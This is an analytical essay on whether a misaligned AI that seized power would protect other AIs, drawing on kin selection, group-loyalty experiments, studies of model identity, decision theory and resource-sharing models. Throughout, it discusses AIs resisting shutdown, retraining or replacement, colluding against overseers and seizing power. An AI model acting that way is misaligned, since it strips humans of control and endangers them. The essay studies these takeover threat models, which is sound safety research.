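# The Assumption That AIs Would Protect One Another After a Misaligned Takeover

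## What the solidarity assumption says and why it matters

Most of the AI systems that people argue about today run on language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train on feedback to follow instructions. An agent is such a model connected to tools (a web browser, a code editor, a company's files) and allowed to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Developers cannot write an agent's goals into it directly, so they reward behaviour they like and hope that training produces the goals they intended. If it doesn't, the system has a misaligned goal, and AI safety researchers worry that a capable enough system with such a goal would try to take power from people.

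*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which informally estimates how many people would die in a misaligned takeover, defines one as a seizure of effectively all power by AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls. The definition excludes power that the AIs buy from humans in deals the AIs largely honour. This report calls the AI or group of AIs that holds power afterwards the victor.

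Discussions of takeover usually focus on what the AI that takes over would do to humans. How it would treat other AIs is a separate question. There could be very many of them by then, and some could be digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and have a welfare of their own. People disagree about whether any current system is a digital mind, but the question of how the AI that takes over would treat other AIs does not depend on the answer.

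The solidarity assumption is the common claim that a misaligned AI that took over would favour and protect other AIs because they are AIs too. People usually base this on shared substrate (all are software running on chips) or shared origin (all came from similar training methods and data). Words like "favour" and "value" here refer to what a system reliably acts to bring about, so the claim can be true or false whether or not the AI that took over feels anything.

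### Where the idea comes from

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up all over the world and kill every human but one. Robots uniting against humans has been a stock feature of robot stories ever since. Čapek's version is stranger than later ones. The factory's director plans to switch from universal robots to national ones, with different colours and languages, so that robots from different factories will hate each other. The robots also spare the one human because he works with his hands, as they do.

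The assumption that there are two sides also appears in serious writing about AI risk, often without any argument for it. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Joe Carlsmith examined the economist Robin Hanson's charge that people who fear AI are treating AIs as an out-group. A commenter on the essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's point, which was that AIs need not form a "natural, unified coalition". The commenter argued that clever people could band together and defeat everyone else, but don't, because hardly anyone thinks of cleverness as a side to be on. The commenter also criticized a takeover story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which "Alex" is the name of both a single copy of a model and all the copies together. Another reader replied that, unless many of the AIs are robustly aligned, the alternatives to a unified coalition would look "functionally the same for us".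 That may be right for humans, but the difference could matter greatly to an AI harmed by what the winners do next.

One contributor to the thread *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* argued that even AIs that want different things have an obvious arrangement to settle on, which is for all of them to gang up on the humans. The contributor compared this to European colonisers, who overran native peoples while fighting each other. That is a decent argument for a coalition, but the colonisers had no particular fondness for one another, so the comparison gives no reason to expect any among AIs.

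A milder form of the idea that a takeover would at least be good for the AIs appears in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. The host, Rob Wiblin, compared two bad futures, one in which AIs dominate humans against their will and one in which humans hold all the power and ignore the interests of AIs. That comparison makes it easy to see a takeover as the future in which AI interests win. Wiblin was only asking whether the two cases were symmetrical, and Shulman, a researcher who has written about digital minds with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, doubted that they were.

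Few people explicitly defend the solidarity assumption. It is mostly implicit in how people frame the subject, and critics have stated it more often than believers have.

### The links in the assumption

As a prediction, the assumption needs several things to hold together. The victor has to class other AIs as its own kind. It has to value that kind. And the valuing has to survive when protection costs something. The probability of the whole is therefore a product:

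P(solidarity) = P(classes) × P(values, given that it classes) × P(pays, given that it values)

Someone who gives each factor 70% ends up at about 34%.

Running on chips does not settle which systems belong to the same group, since spam filters and washing machine controllers run on chips too. Carlsmith points out that human ethics also depends on drawing such lines: people need some account of why they may eat an apple but not a baby, or own a laptop but not a slave. He is writing about how humans draw the line, but the victor would face the same choice. It could include everything that came out of similar training, or it could equally include only systems that share its goals or exceed some level of ability, which would leave out most AIs. Čapek's robots used manual labour as their criterion.

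An AI could also recognize other AIs as its own kind without caring about them. People know they are mammals, and they farm other mammals. There are arguments from kinship and similarity that AIs would care more about each other than people do about other mammals. There are also experimental hints, such as AI–AI bias, the tendency of language models to choose items described in AI-written text over items described by people. Neither the arguments nor the experiments address whether an AI would protect other AIs if it had to give up something it wanted.

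The most useful discussion of how many resources protection would take is about humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* starts from the premise that a victor with no motive to keep humans alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Keeping them alive would probably use well under a billionth of the resources the victor could eventually reach, so a tiny motive might be enough. The author guesses that such a motive is perhaps 85% likely to exist and gives the reasons it might not be enough a probability of around 20%. One reader objected that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their budget on apples, but buys only peaches. Likewise, the reader argued, preserving the Earth might mean giving up a whole galaxy, and a victor with only a slight preference for humans would always choose the galaxy. The author replied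 that "slight caring" meant something stronger than a slight preference, namely actually giving up a billionth of one's resources when the choice comes.

Sparing the humans who already exist would be close to a one-time sacrifice of resources, because their population is fixed. Other AIs would be the victorious AI's workforce, so treating them well could mean forgoing the most efficient worker design in every mine and factory for as long as the economy runs. Competition for resources would make that even harder. A motive strong enough to spare eight billion people could therefore be far too weak to protect other AIs.

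The victor might instead protect other AIs only because it benefits from doing so. The same notes make this distinction for humans, whom the victor might keep alive because it cares about them a little or because other powerful parties compensate it. Other AIs could offer the victor useful work or trade, or they could be credibly able to fight back if attacked. While it lasted, this protection would look like solidarity from the outside. It would end when the victor stopped benefiting, and it would never extend to an AI that had nothing to offer and nobody to offer something on its behalf.

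### What solidarity is not

People often confuse solidarity with coordination, which means acting together because it serves each party's own goals and doesn't require caring about the other party. Several AIs could cooperate perfectly to seize power even if some of them would discard the others soon afterwards. So if researchers catch AIs colluding against their overseers, they learn something important about the risk of takeover but little about how the AIs would treat one another afterwards.

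An AI's identification with its own copies is a separate case. A developer can run thousands of instances of one model at once, all with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). A system that treats those instances as itself would protect them out of something closer to self-interest. It might be intensely loyal to ten million copies and not care about a model from another company. Cotra uses "Alex" for both a single AI and the whole group of copies, which makes it easy to assume the group is united without explaining why.

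Another possible motive is general kindness, a concern for all minds whatever they are made of. This would be very good news, because it would protect people as well as digital minds. Anyone who expects the victor to kill humans but protect AIs therefore has to assume a motive that favours AIs in particular.

The motives differ on whether to protect a party that has no power. The table lists whom the victor would have reason to protect under each motive.

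| The victor's motive | A weak AI from another developer, with nothing to trade | A copy of the victor | A powerless human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coordination | No | Only while useful | No |
| Identification with its copies | No | Yes | No |
| General kindness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Whether preventing a takeover also protects digital minds

The practical stakes come from a conflict between AI safety and AI welfare, which Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims set out in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), in *Philosophical Studies*. Safety researchers constrain AI systems, watch them, deceive them in tests, alter their dispositions and shut them down. Doing these things to humans or animals would raise obvious ethical questions. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that, if AI systems might be capable of faring badly, there is a moderately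 strong tension between keeping people safe from them and treating them well. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent literature, singles this out as the sharpest conceptual contribution of that work. *AI alignment versus AI ethical treatment* (2025), in *Analytic Philosophy*, argues for a related conflict and notes that the obvious way to avoid it, not creating systems that merit moral consideration, may be unrealistic.

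Others think the conflict is real but overstated. *Understand, align, cooperate* objects to the question "whose side are you on?", arguing that many of the best measures for protecting AI systems would protect humans too.

All of this concerns what humans do to AIs while humans are in charge. The claim that AIs would be better off if humans lost control goes further, and people who assume solidarity can easily make that claim without noticing. If the assumption is true, someone who cares about digital minds has some reason to fear a takeover less, but if it is false, preventing a takeover may protect digital minds along with everyone else.

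Shulman, answering Wiblin, argues that the solidarity assumption fails. Suppose training produces AIs whose habits revolve around their own reward signal, and these AIs take over. They want to keep the signal high indefinitely, so their civilisation ends up guarding the particular chips and server farms that hold it. As it expands, it creates whatever AI beings are convenient for that purpose. If asteroid-mining robots work better when they suffer at missing a speck of dust, the victor may build them that way, much as humans created factory farming. Ten billion humans deciding the fate of a trillion trillion AIs would be more lopsided than any dictatorship in history, but a rogue AI would also rule over a comparable number.

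Every step of Shulman's story is conditional, and he attached no probability to it. It does show that being an AI gives the victor no automatic reason to spare other AIs. A commenter on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* read him as arguing that takeover could be even worse for AI welfare than human rule. The passage by itself supports a weaker claim, that the victor would be as free as humans are now to make whatever minds suit it. The stronger reading depends on another part of the interview, where Shulman expects that humans who keep control will eventually understand AI minds well, with the help of advanced AI assistants, and so have a chance to repair early mistakes.

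Matthew Barnett comes closest to holding that a takeover need not be a great loss, though his argument mostly doesn't depend on solidarity among AIs. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he considers total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, whoever enjoys it. On that view, AIs need not share human preferences, as long as they matter morally and get what they want. He thinks unaligned AIs could easily be conscious. He also expects their values to be less alien than those of the standard example, a machine that wants only paperclips, because developers would pretrain them largely on human data. He concludes that from this standpoint the value of alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral, though the work is clearly good for people now alive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes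 as an opponent, finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. Barnett replies that even a profit-maximiser could be conscious and take satisfaction in its profits.

The weak point here is Barnett's premise that AIs will probably get what they prefer with or without alignment work. This is nearly true by definition for the AIs in charge, but it does not follow for the AIs that work for them. Shulman's mining robots would also have preferences, and how they fare depends on how the victor builds them. Barnett does argue that whether subordinate minds are conscious will depend mainly on what is efficient to produce, in aligned and unaligned futures alike, and that humans already create most conscious animals as a means to something else, such as meat. That is a fair criticism of human rule, but it suggests that the two futures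 would be about equally good for subordinate minds, and it gives no reason to expect the victor to treat them better than humans would.

In later comments, Barnett calls AIs "a new class of sapient beings" and predicts that humans will coexist with them peacefully, but says that, peaceful or not, the outcome "matters for them too". A related essay, *The standard case for delaying AI*, grants that a utilitarian could coherently favour delay if misaligned AI would lead to immense suffering. On that point, the disagreement with Shulman is less about ethics than about what a victor would do with the AIs under its control.

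## Reasons to expect AIs to favour their own kind

How a victorious AI would treat the AIs under its control depends on its motives by then, which could have come to include loyalty to AIs in several ways. Most arguments for such loyalty are that AIs would share something that makes humans or other animals loyal, such as family ties, group membership or a common enemy. One argument instead comes from decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and is that AIs may have reason to cooperate simply because they reason alike.

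### Kinship

Helping others at one's own expense looks like a trait that evolution should remove, since it lowers the helper's chances of reproducing. But relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene for helping relatives can spread even while it harms the individuals who carry it. Biologists call this kin selection. In 1964 the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when it happens. A gene for helping spreads when

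r × b > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in reproductive success, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so the benefit to a sibling has to be more than twice the cost. For cousins, with an r of 0.125, it has to be more than eight times the cost. For clones, r is 1, so the benefit only has to exceed the cost.

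*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies this idea to AI and makes the most direct case for solidarity. Evolution doesn't need DNA. It needs individuals that differ, new individuals that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others. AI development plausibly has all of these, because agents will have different goals and abilities, developers build new models by modifying or imitating old ones, and the more useful models get copied more. AIs also resemble one another much more than they resemble people. The paper therefore expects kin selection to make AIs "nepotistic toward one another". (It states Hamilton's condition backwards, so that the ratio of cost to benefit has to exceed relatedness, but the argument survives the slip.)

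Hamilton's rule has held in simulations of artificial agents. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of eight small robots that foraged for food. Each robot inherited 33 numbers that set the connections of its neural network. A robot that pushed a food item to the right wall could keep the reward or share it among the other seven. The researchers ran 500 generations of selection for each of 25 combinations of relatedness and cost of sharing. Sharing became common wherever relatedness (r) exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b). Among unrelated robots it stayed close to zero, even when the cost was a hundredth of the benefit.

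Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, got a similar result without scoring the agents. Up to 2,500 agents lived in a grid world, ate plants, and reproduced when they had enough energy. Offspring got a copy of their parent's network weights with small random changes. In worlds where infants struggled to survive, parents evolved to feed their young at their own expense. The feeding depended partly on parents being able to recognize their offspring, and even more on offspring being born next to them. When the researchers scattered newborns at random, the pattern became much weaker.

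These agents became loyal to their own families, though, not to agents in general. This is because r measures how much more alike two individuals are than the average pair in the population, not the fraction of genes they share. Any two humans share more than 99% of their DNA, so if r were that fraction, Hamilton's rule would predict near-universal self-sacrifice. Because r is relative to the average, something all AIs have in common, such as having learned from the same internet text, adds nothing to it when AIs compete with each other. Two AIs from rival companies could count as unrelated. Hamilton later argued that selection can even favour harming individuals who are less related than average.

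The kinship argument is most plausible while AIs are competing with humans. After a takeover, the remaining competition would be among AIs, and kin selection would then favour the victor's own lineage. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* includes an example that fits this better than the paper's conclusion does. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, and infanticide accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. The paper also warns that unchecked evolution could leave AIs "locked in perpetual conflict" with one another, because selfish individuals do well at the expense of generous ones.

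Current AI training also seems unlikely to produce kin loyalty. Waibel and colleagues conclude that the principle extends to synthetic organisms with heritable properties, and weights that a developer copies into the next model are heritable enough. But kin loyalty evolves only if helping relatives increases the number of copies of the helping trait. Ordinary training adjusts one set of weights to get higher scores on tasks. If a copy gave up some of its score to help another model, training would make that behaviour rarer.

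Training many copies together on a shared reward comes closer to the biological case. If one copy's sacrifice raises the team's score, training reinforces the sacrifice in every copy, because they all have the same weights. This could produce real loyalty within a team of copies. Competition between AI companies also selects among models, because developers build on the ones that sell. But customers have little reason to pay for a model that spends effort looking after other companies' models, so this selection would probably work against a general loyalty to AIs.

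### Group loyalty

People also favour groups that have nothing to do with family, and it takes very little to make them do it. In experiments published in 1971, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys they were being grouped by a trivial trait, such as whether they had over- or underestimated the number of dots on a screen, or which of two abstract painters they preferred, but actually assigned them at random. Each boy then split small amounts of money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He couldn't give money to himself and had nothing to gain from favouring his own group, but most boys favoured it anyway. They often gave their own group less than they could have, if that widened its lead over the other group.

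Language models learn from text in which people constantly take sides, so they may pick up the same habit. If they do, other AIs are an obvious group for them to side with, because stories and news reports so often treat AIs as one side. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives a different reason for expecting AIs to see one another as part of their group and to compete with humans. Groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups unless the humans added something of value, so AIs would do better by forming their own. But the paper also mentions that chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and viciously attack other troops, and AIs could just as easily divide into rival groups.

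The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues have studied how models describe themselves, which gives some evidence about where they would draw the line. In *models differ in identity propensities*, which reports experiments from this project, the researchers gave 13 models from six companies a written description of what they were. They then asked each model to rate a switch to other descriptions on a five-point scale. The descriptions located the model's "self" in different places:

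- a single conversation
- the weights
- all the instances running at once (the "collective")
- the model family across versions (the "lineage")
- the character that persists across conversations
- the model together with its tools, memory and social context

Starting from a minimal prompt, 11 of the 13 models rated the character highest. Ratings of the collective varied most. GPT-4o rated it fairly positively, at 3.36, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it almost entirely, and GPT-5.2 never chose it even after the researchers had assigned it. Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4 were also more attracted to the lineage than later Claude models were. If these ratings predicted loyalty, some newer models would feel little loyalty to their own running copies, let alone to AIs from other companies.

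None of the options was "AIs in general". The nearest test was a separate experiment on 15 models, where one description defined the model as a member of a research collaboration across several AI companies. On a scale from −2 to +2, that description averaged −0.81, while those based on the weights and the character both averaged nearly +0.6. In their explanations, the models described membership of an organization as external to what they were. This is slight evidence against models naturally feeling that they belong to a wider group of AIs, although a research collaboration is an odd stand-in for one.

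Models also tended to keep whichever of the six identities the researchers assigned, rating it between 4.49 and 4.96 on average and ranking it first 75–96% of the time. A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, disputes the claim that only coherent identities last. A developer, or a victor designing its own workforce, could therefore probably make a model identify with almost any group. Models do not seem to reliably learn from human text where to draw the line between their own group and others.

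Developers may already be changing which AIs a model counts as its own kind, without intending to. *models differ in identity propensities* suggests that companies probably trained models to resist "spiral personas", self-replicating characters that had spread through chatbot conversations, and that this also made models averse to seeing themselves as a collective. It calls the change regrettable, partly because an AI that runs many subagents is itself a collective, and it would be better if it weren't nasty to them.

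These ratings come from single replies to artificial questions, and developers train models in how to talk about themselves. A model also gives up nothing by rating an identity, so the ratings show little about whether it would make sacrifices for others who share that identity. Tajfel's boys took sides readily, but much of what they did was to put the other group at a disadvantage, which is different from looking after their own members. A victorious AI with that habit might stop identifying with other AIs once humans were no longer competitors.

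### Shared substrate

Shared substrate is perhaps the most common reason people give for expecting AIs to be loyal to one another, but by itself it is the weakest. People are not loyal to wasps, although both are made of carbon compounds, have the same kind of cells and descend from a common ancestor. A physical similarity produces loyalty only if something makes an agent respond to it.

In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots with no memory evolved to help often when their partner was always a clone of themselves. When partners were instead random and unrelated, the robots evolved to help less often than chance would predict, even though they all had identical hardware.

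AIs might side with one another even though humans feel no loyalty to wasps as fellow carbon-based life. Humans don't think of being carbon-based as a side because they have never faced a serious opponent made of anything else. A conflict between humans and AIs would change that, and could make substrate an obvious way to tell the sides apart. Developers could also give a model the idea directly, for example by training it to care about the welfare of digital minds, and this care could later diverge from its concern for people. The victor might then favour digital minds in particular, but the motive would have come from its training and would have little to do with the chips.

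AIs that run on similar hardware might be able to inspect each other's weights and check whether a promise is sincere, which would make trust easier. However, a victor that could read another AI's weights could probably rewrite them too. Similar hardware can also make AIs rivals, because one AI can directly use the chips another is running on, and it makes the losers easy to replace. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a deleted digital mind can be replaced immediately by a copy of the newest edition. They think economic pressure could lead to the frequent erasure of "obsolete" minds in favour of ones that produce more on the same hardware.

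### Similar reasoning

Another argument doesn't require AIs to care about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts both will defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

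Suppose the players are AIs with similar weights and training, so that the second makes the same choice as the first with probability q and the opposite choice otherwise. The first player's expected payoff from cooperating is 3q. Its expected payoff from defecting is q + 5(1 − q), which is 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, so q must be greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

The result is sensitive to what the second player does when it doesn't mirror the first.

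| When it doesn't mirror, the second player | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting | Cooperating is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | 3q | 5 − 4q | q > 5/7 |
| Cooperates anyway | 3 | 5 − 4q | q > 1/2 |
| Defects anyway | 3q | 1 | q > 1/3 |

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because they hold that an agent should count only the effects of its choice, and one player's cooperation doesn't cause the other's. Whichever choice the second player makes, the first does better by defecting, so similarity is irrelevant. Evidential decision theorists reply that the first player's choice is evidence about what the second will do, and that an agent should prefer to learn that both cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) study the argument with language models. They don't try to settle the dispute,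 but they cite an Anthropic evaluation that found more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. A victor might therefore accept the argument, though nobody knows whether it would.

Similarity can also support cooperation in a way that avoids this dispute. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld and colleagues, considers agents that, before acting, see a number showing how different their decision rules are. Each agent can either cooperate, which gives the other agent 3, or defect, which gives itself 1. Suppose the number is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and each agent cooperates whenever the number is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3. An agent that lowers its threshold to 0.8 defects 40% of the time and gains 0.4 from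 doing so. But the other agent now sees a larger difference and defects 20% of the time, so the first agent loses 0.6. Even a causal decision theorist would leave the threshold at 1, because changing it affects what the other agent does.

This kind of cooperation isn't automatic. In the paper's machine learning experiments, agents that started from random weights and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only after pretraining that taught them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated opponents.

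Language models already respond to claims of similarity. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning like a causal decision theorist. Individual gain was an important consideration throughout the models' written reasoning, while the welfare of both players was mostly absent, so the models cooperated largely because it seemed to benefit them individually.

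Some of the results are closer to Tajfel's. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude models still responded to the score when the researchers said it came from comparing random coin tosses. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. A label of similarity seems to have some influence on models even when it carries no information, which is perhaps the best evidence in these experiments for something like group feeling.

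AIs may also overestimate how similar they are to one another. Models that read another model's answers and reasoning generally rated it as highly similar to themselves. On a set of very hard exam questions, these ratings were far higher than the rate at which the models actually gave the same answers. An AI that sees its own way of thinking in every other AI might cooperate more widely than a careful calculation would recommend. However, Kundu and colleagues cite a study in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other to reason the same way, not on whether they were the same model. If so, AIs would favour agents that reason as they do, which could exclude many AIs and might include some humans.

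For solidarity after a takeover, the more serious problem is that the argument stops working when one side has no power. Take the payoffs from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, but let g be the amount that the weaker player can give the stronger one by cooperating. If the weaker player mirrors with probability q and otherwise does the opposite, the stronger player does better by cooperating only when

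g × (2q − 1) > 1

If g is 3, this requires q to be greater than 2/3. If g is 1 or less, even being exact copies is not enough. A powerless AI has a g of zero, so the victor would lose nothing by defecting, even if the two AIs' choices matched perfectly.

The paper's main theorem has the same limitation. It shows that a suitable measure of similarity can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the other did its worst, but no others. A victor that controls everything can guarantee itself everything, so similarity cannot sustain an outcome in which it gives some of that up for weaker AIs, unless it already values them. Shulman and Bostrom similarly worry that dividing resources by bargaining power comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

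A defender of the assumption might reply that similar AIs elsewhere could hold power over copies of the victor, and that sparing the weak here might be evidence that those AIs would spare the weak there. This isn't absurd, but the victor would have to accept evidential decision theory, believe that such places exist, and think that the rulers there would choose as it does. If it rejected any of these, similarity would give it no reason to protect a powerless AI.

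### Common enemies and common dangers

Before a takeover, AIs with very different goals would share an important interest in resisting human control, since humans can shut any of them down, retrain them or replace them with a newer model. An AI that couldn't resist alone might succeed together with others, so it would have reason to protect them. Even an AI that dislikes its allies' goals may prefer their continued existence to a future in which humans keep control. Shared danger is a common reason for rivals to work together, so this is a good argument that AIs could form a coalition. A coalition isn't guaranteed, though, since humans could reward an AI for informing on the others.

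A successful takeover would remove the coalition's reason to exist. Once humans could no longer threaten the victor, it would not need its allies' help against them, and the allies' ability to fight would make them the most serious remaining threat. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together and were enemies within a few years of winning. AI allies might foresee this and demand guarantees before joining, but whether those guarantees would hold is a question about bargaining. An AI too weak to be an ally would not get any guarantees.

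AIs that return each other's favours in peacetime also do so only while both sides benefit. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* makes this point about reciprocity between AIs and humans, comparing humans to ravens, with which people rarely cooperate. It expects reciprocity to emerge among AIs, but an AI that fell far enough behind the others would be in the ravens' position too.

AIs' common vulnerability would also change after a takeover. An AI that humans might edit or delete would benefit from a general rule against editing or deleting AIs, and might sincerely support one. Once the victor controlled editing and deletion, the rule would mainly restrict the victor. All AIs would still face some dangers, including power failures, damage to data centres and malicious software. But protecting the data centres would protect only what the victor chose to run in them.

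One version of the argument could still apply after the takeover. A victor might expect a more capable AI, perhaps one it built itself, to overtake it eventually, and so want to establish a custom that the strong do not discard the weak. If the successor adopted the custom, the victor would benefit from having kept it. But this would work only if the successor's behaviour depended on how the victor had treated weaker AIs. A victor that designed its successor could try to build in loyalty to itself, and would then have no need to be kind to anyone else.

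## Different goals and competition for resources

An AI that made its successor loyal to itself would be protecting its own goals. The theoretical case against solidarity is that AIs' goals can differ even after similar training, and AIs with different goals compete for the same chips, energy and raw materials. How a weaker AI fared would then depend on how much the winner valued it and how much trouble it could cause.

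### Why intelligence doesn't bring loyalty

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something a mind pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the ends are. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. More intelligence would make it better at counting sand but wouldn't make it question that goal.

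Bostrom says an intelligent alien from a social species might well show in-group loyalty because evolution shaped it, but an artificial mind need not have any. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that the covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had apparently not asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. People may be making the same kind of mistake if they expect AIs to stand by each other because humans in their position would.

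Some philosophers hold that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved to act on it. If so, a highly intelligent victor might treat other minds well because it is right. Bostrom replies that a mind could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability moral understanding requires. This view wouldn't support the solidarity assumption much even if it were true, since a victor that acted on moral truths would presumably protect people too.

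A better objection is that the thesis is about which minds could exist, and we can infer little from it about which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing might be hard in practice. Even so, training on human writing and human feedback probably makes some goals far more likely than counting sand. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI made by copying a human brain in detail, which might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model isn't a copy of anyone, but it could still pick up human habits of taking sides. So the thesis shows only that intelligence alone wouldn't make an AI loyal to other AIs, and that something in training would have to.

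### Why most goals call for more resources

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. An agent that no longer exists usually can't pursue its goal, so most agents have a reason to survive even if they place no value on survival itself. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, lists power and resources as similarly useful for almost any goal. Energy and computing power, for example, would help an AI whether its goal was to count sand, make paperclips or prove theorems.

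The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose earlier papers Bostrom credits, called these tendencies "basic drives" and said an advanced AI will have them unless something counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they want. Similarly, an AI could take another AI's chips because doing so would help it achieve its goals, without feeling any urge to take them.

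AIs with different goals can still compete for the same resources. An AI that wants to count grains of sand and one that wants to make paperclips would both want the same power station, and neither can use electricity that the other has already used. Bostrom also suggests that software agents, which can copy themselves and change hardware, may care less about preserving a particular copy than about preserving their goals. If an AI like this won a takeover, it might regard anything that shared its goals as a continuation of itself, and an AI with other goals as just occupying hardware it could use.

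Some goals do not require endless resources, however. An AI that only had to clean one room could stop when the room was clean. Salib responds that a powerful AI might keep rechecking its work, using a large share of the world's resources to remove the last possibility of error. A system that maximises its probability of success could do this, but one that accepts a good enough result would stop.

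The way a system was trained may also limit the worry. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* concludes that systems that learn by imitating people pose little existential risk, unlike long-term planners such as agents that learn from rewards. Current language-model agents have been trained with both imitation and rewards. Any AI capable of taking over the world would probably be a long-term planner, however it started out.

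Another objection is that humans also have uses for power and resources, but they don't all try to take over the world. One reply, from an exchange about *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, is that humans don't act as one agent and most of them care at least a little about others. A unified human agent with enough power and no concern for anyone else's freedom or welfare plausibly would try to take control. But according to the reply, the outcome becomes hard to predict if the agent is less unified or cares somewhat about others. The same uncertainty applies to a victor that cares a little about other AIs.

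Several of these objections are weaker once a takeover has happened, because an AI with modest wants has little reason to take over. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes the related point that impatient AIs would care less about seizing power and be more willing to accept deals from humans. If several AIs held power and only some wanted rapid industrial expansion, it would still happen unless the others coordinated to prevent it or fought. So the AIs that ended up in charge would probably be acquisitive, even if most AIs were not.

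### How much a victor would give away

Suppose the victor controls everything and chooses a share x to keep, leaving 1 − x for other AIs. Let w be how much it cares about their share compared with its own. If the benefit of a share grows with its logarithm, the victor maximises

ln(x) + w·ln(1 − x)

With a logarithm, every doubling of resources is worth the same, so each extra unit matters less as the total grows. At the best value of x, moving a tiny amount from one side to the other makes no difference, which means that 1/x = w/(1 − x). The victor therefore gives away

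1 − x = w/(1 + w)

If w is 0.01, the victor gives away just under 1%. Even 1% of everything it could eventually reach would be an enormous amount, so in this model a faint concern for other AIs could help them a lot.

If an extra unit is always worth the same to the victor, as an extra paperclip might be to a paperclip-maker, the victor maximises x + w(1 − x). It loses 1 and gains w for each unit it gives away, so it gives away nothing if w is below 1, even if w is 0.99.

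Most cases lie between the logarithmic and the linear. Suppose the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the share raised to the power s, where s is 1 in the logarithmic case and 0 in the linear one. The victor then gives away w^(1/s) units for every unit it keeps.

| How quickly extra resources lose value (s) | Share given away when w = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 9% |
| 1 | About 1% |
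| 0.5 | About 0.01% |
| 0.2 | About one ten-billionth |
| 0 | Nothing |

The same slight concern can lead to a generous gift or to none, depending on how soon the victor has enough of what it wants. The dispute over peaches and apples in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is largely about this. The reader who denied that caring slightly leads to sharing slightly had something close to the linear victor in mind. The author accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to leave people alone, but thought it natural for a mind to care in other ways too. The author also pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

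Another reader described a victor that has linear preferences and spares people anyway. It loses 1 unit of value for each living person it kills, and it values a star in human hands at 10 units and a star in its own hands at 1,000. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them, but it would never give them a star. The reader put the chance that training would produce a preference like this at only about 1%, and the chance that the victor would care even a little for any reason at no more than 10–15%. The notes rate slight caring as likely, and give about a 30% chance that the victor would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping humans alive. These are guesses about whether a victor would care about humans, and the gap between them shows how little anyone knows about w.

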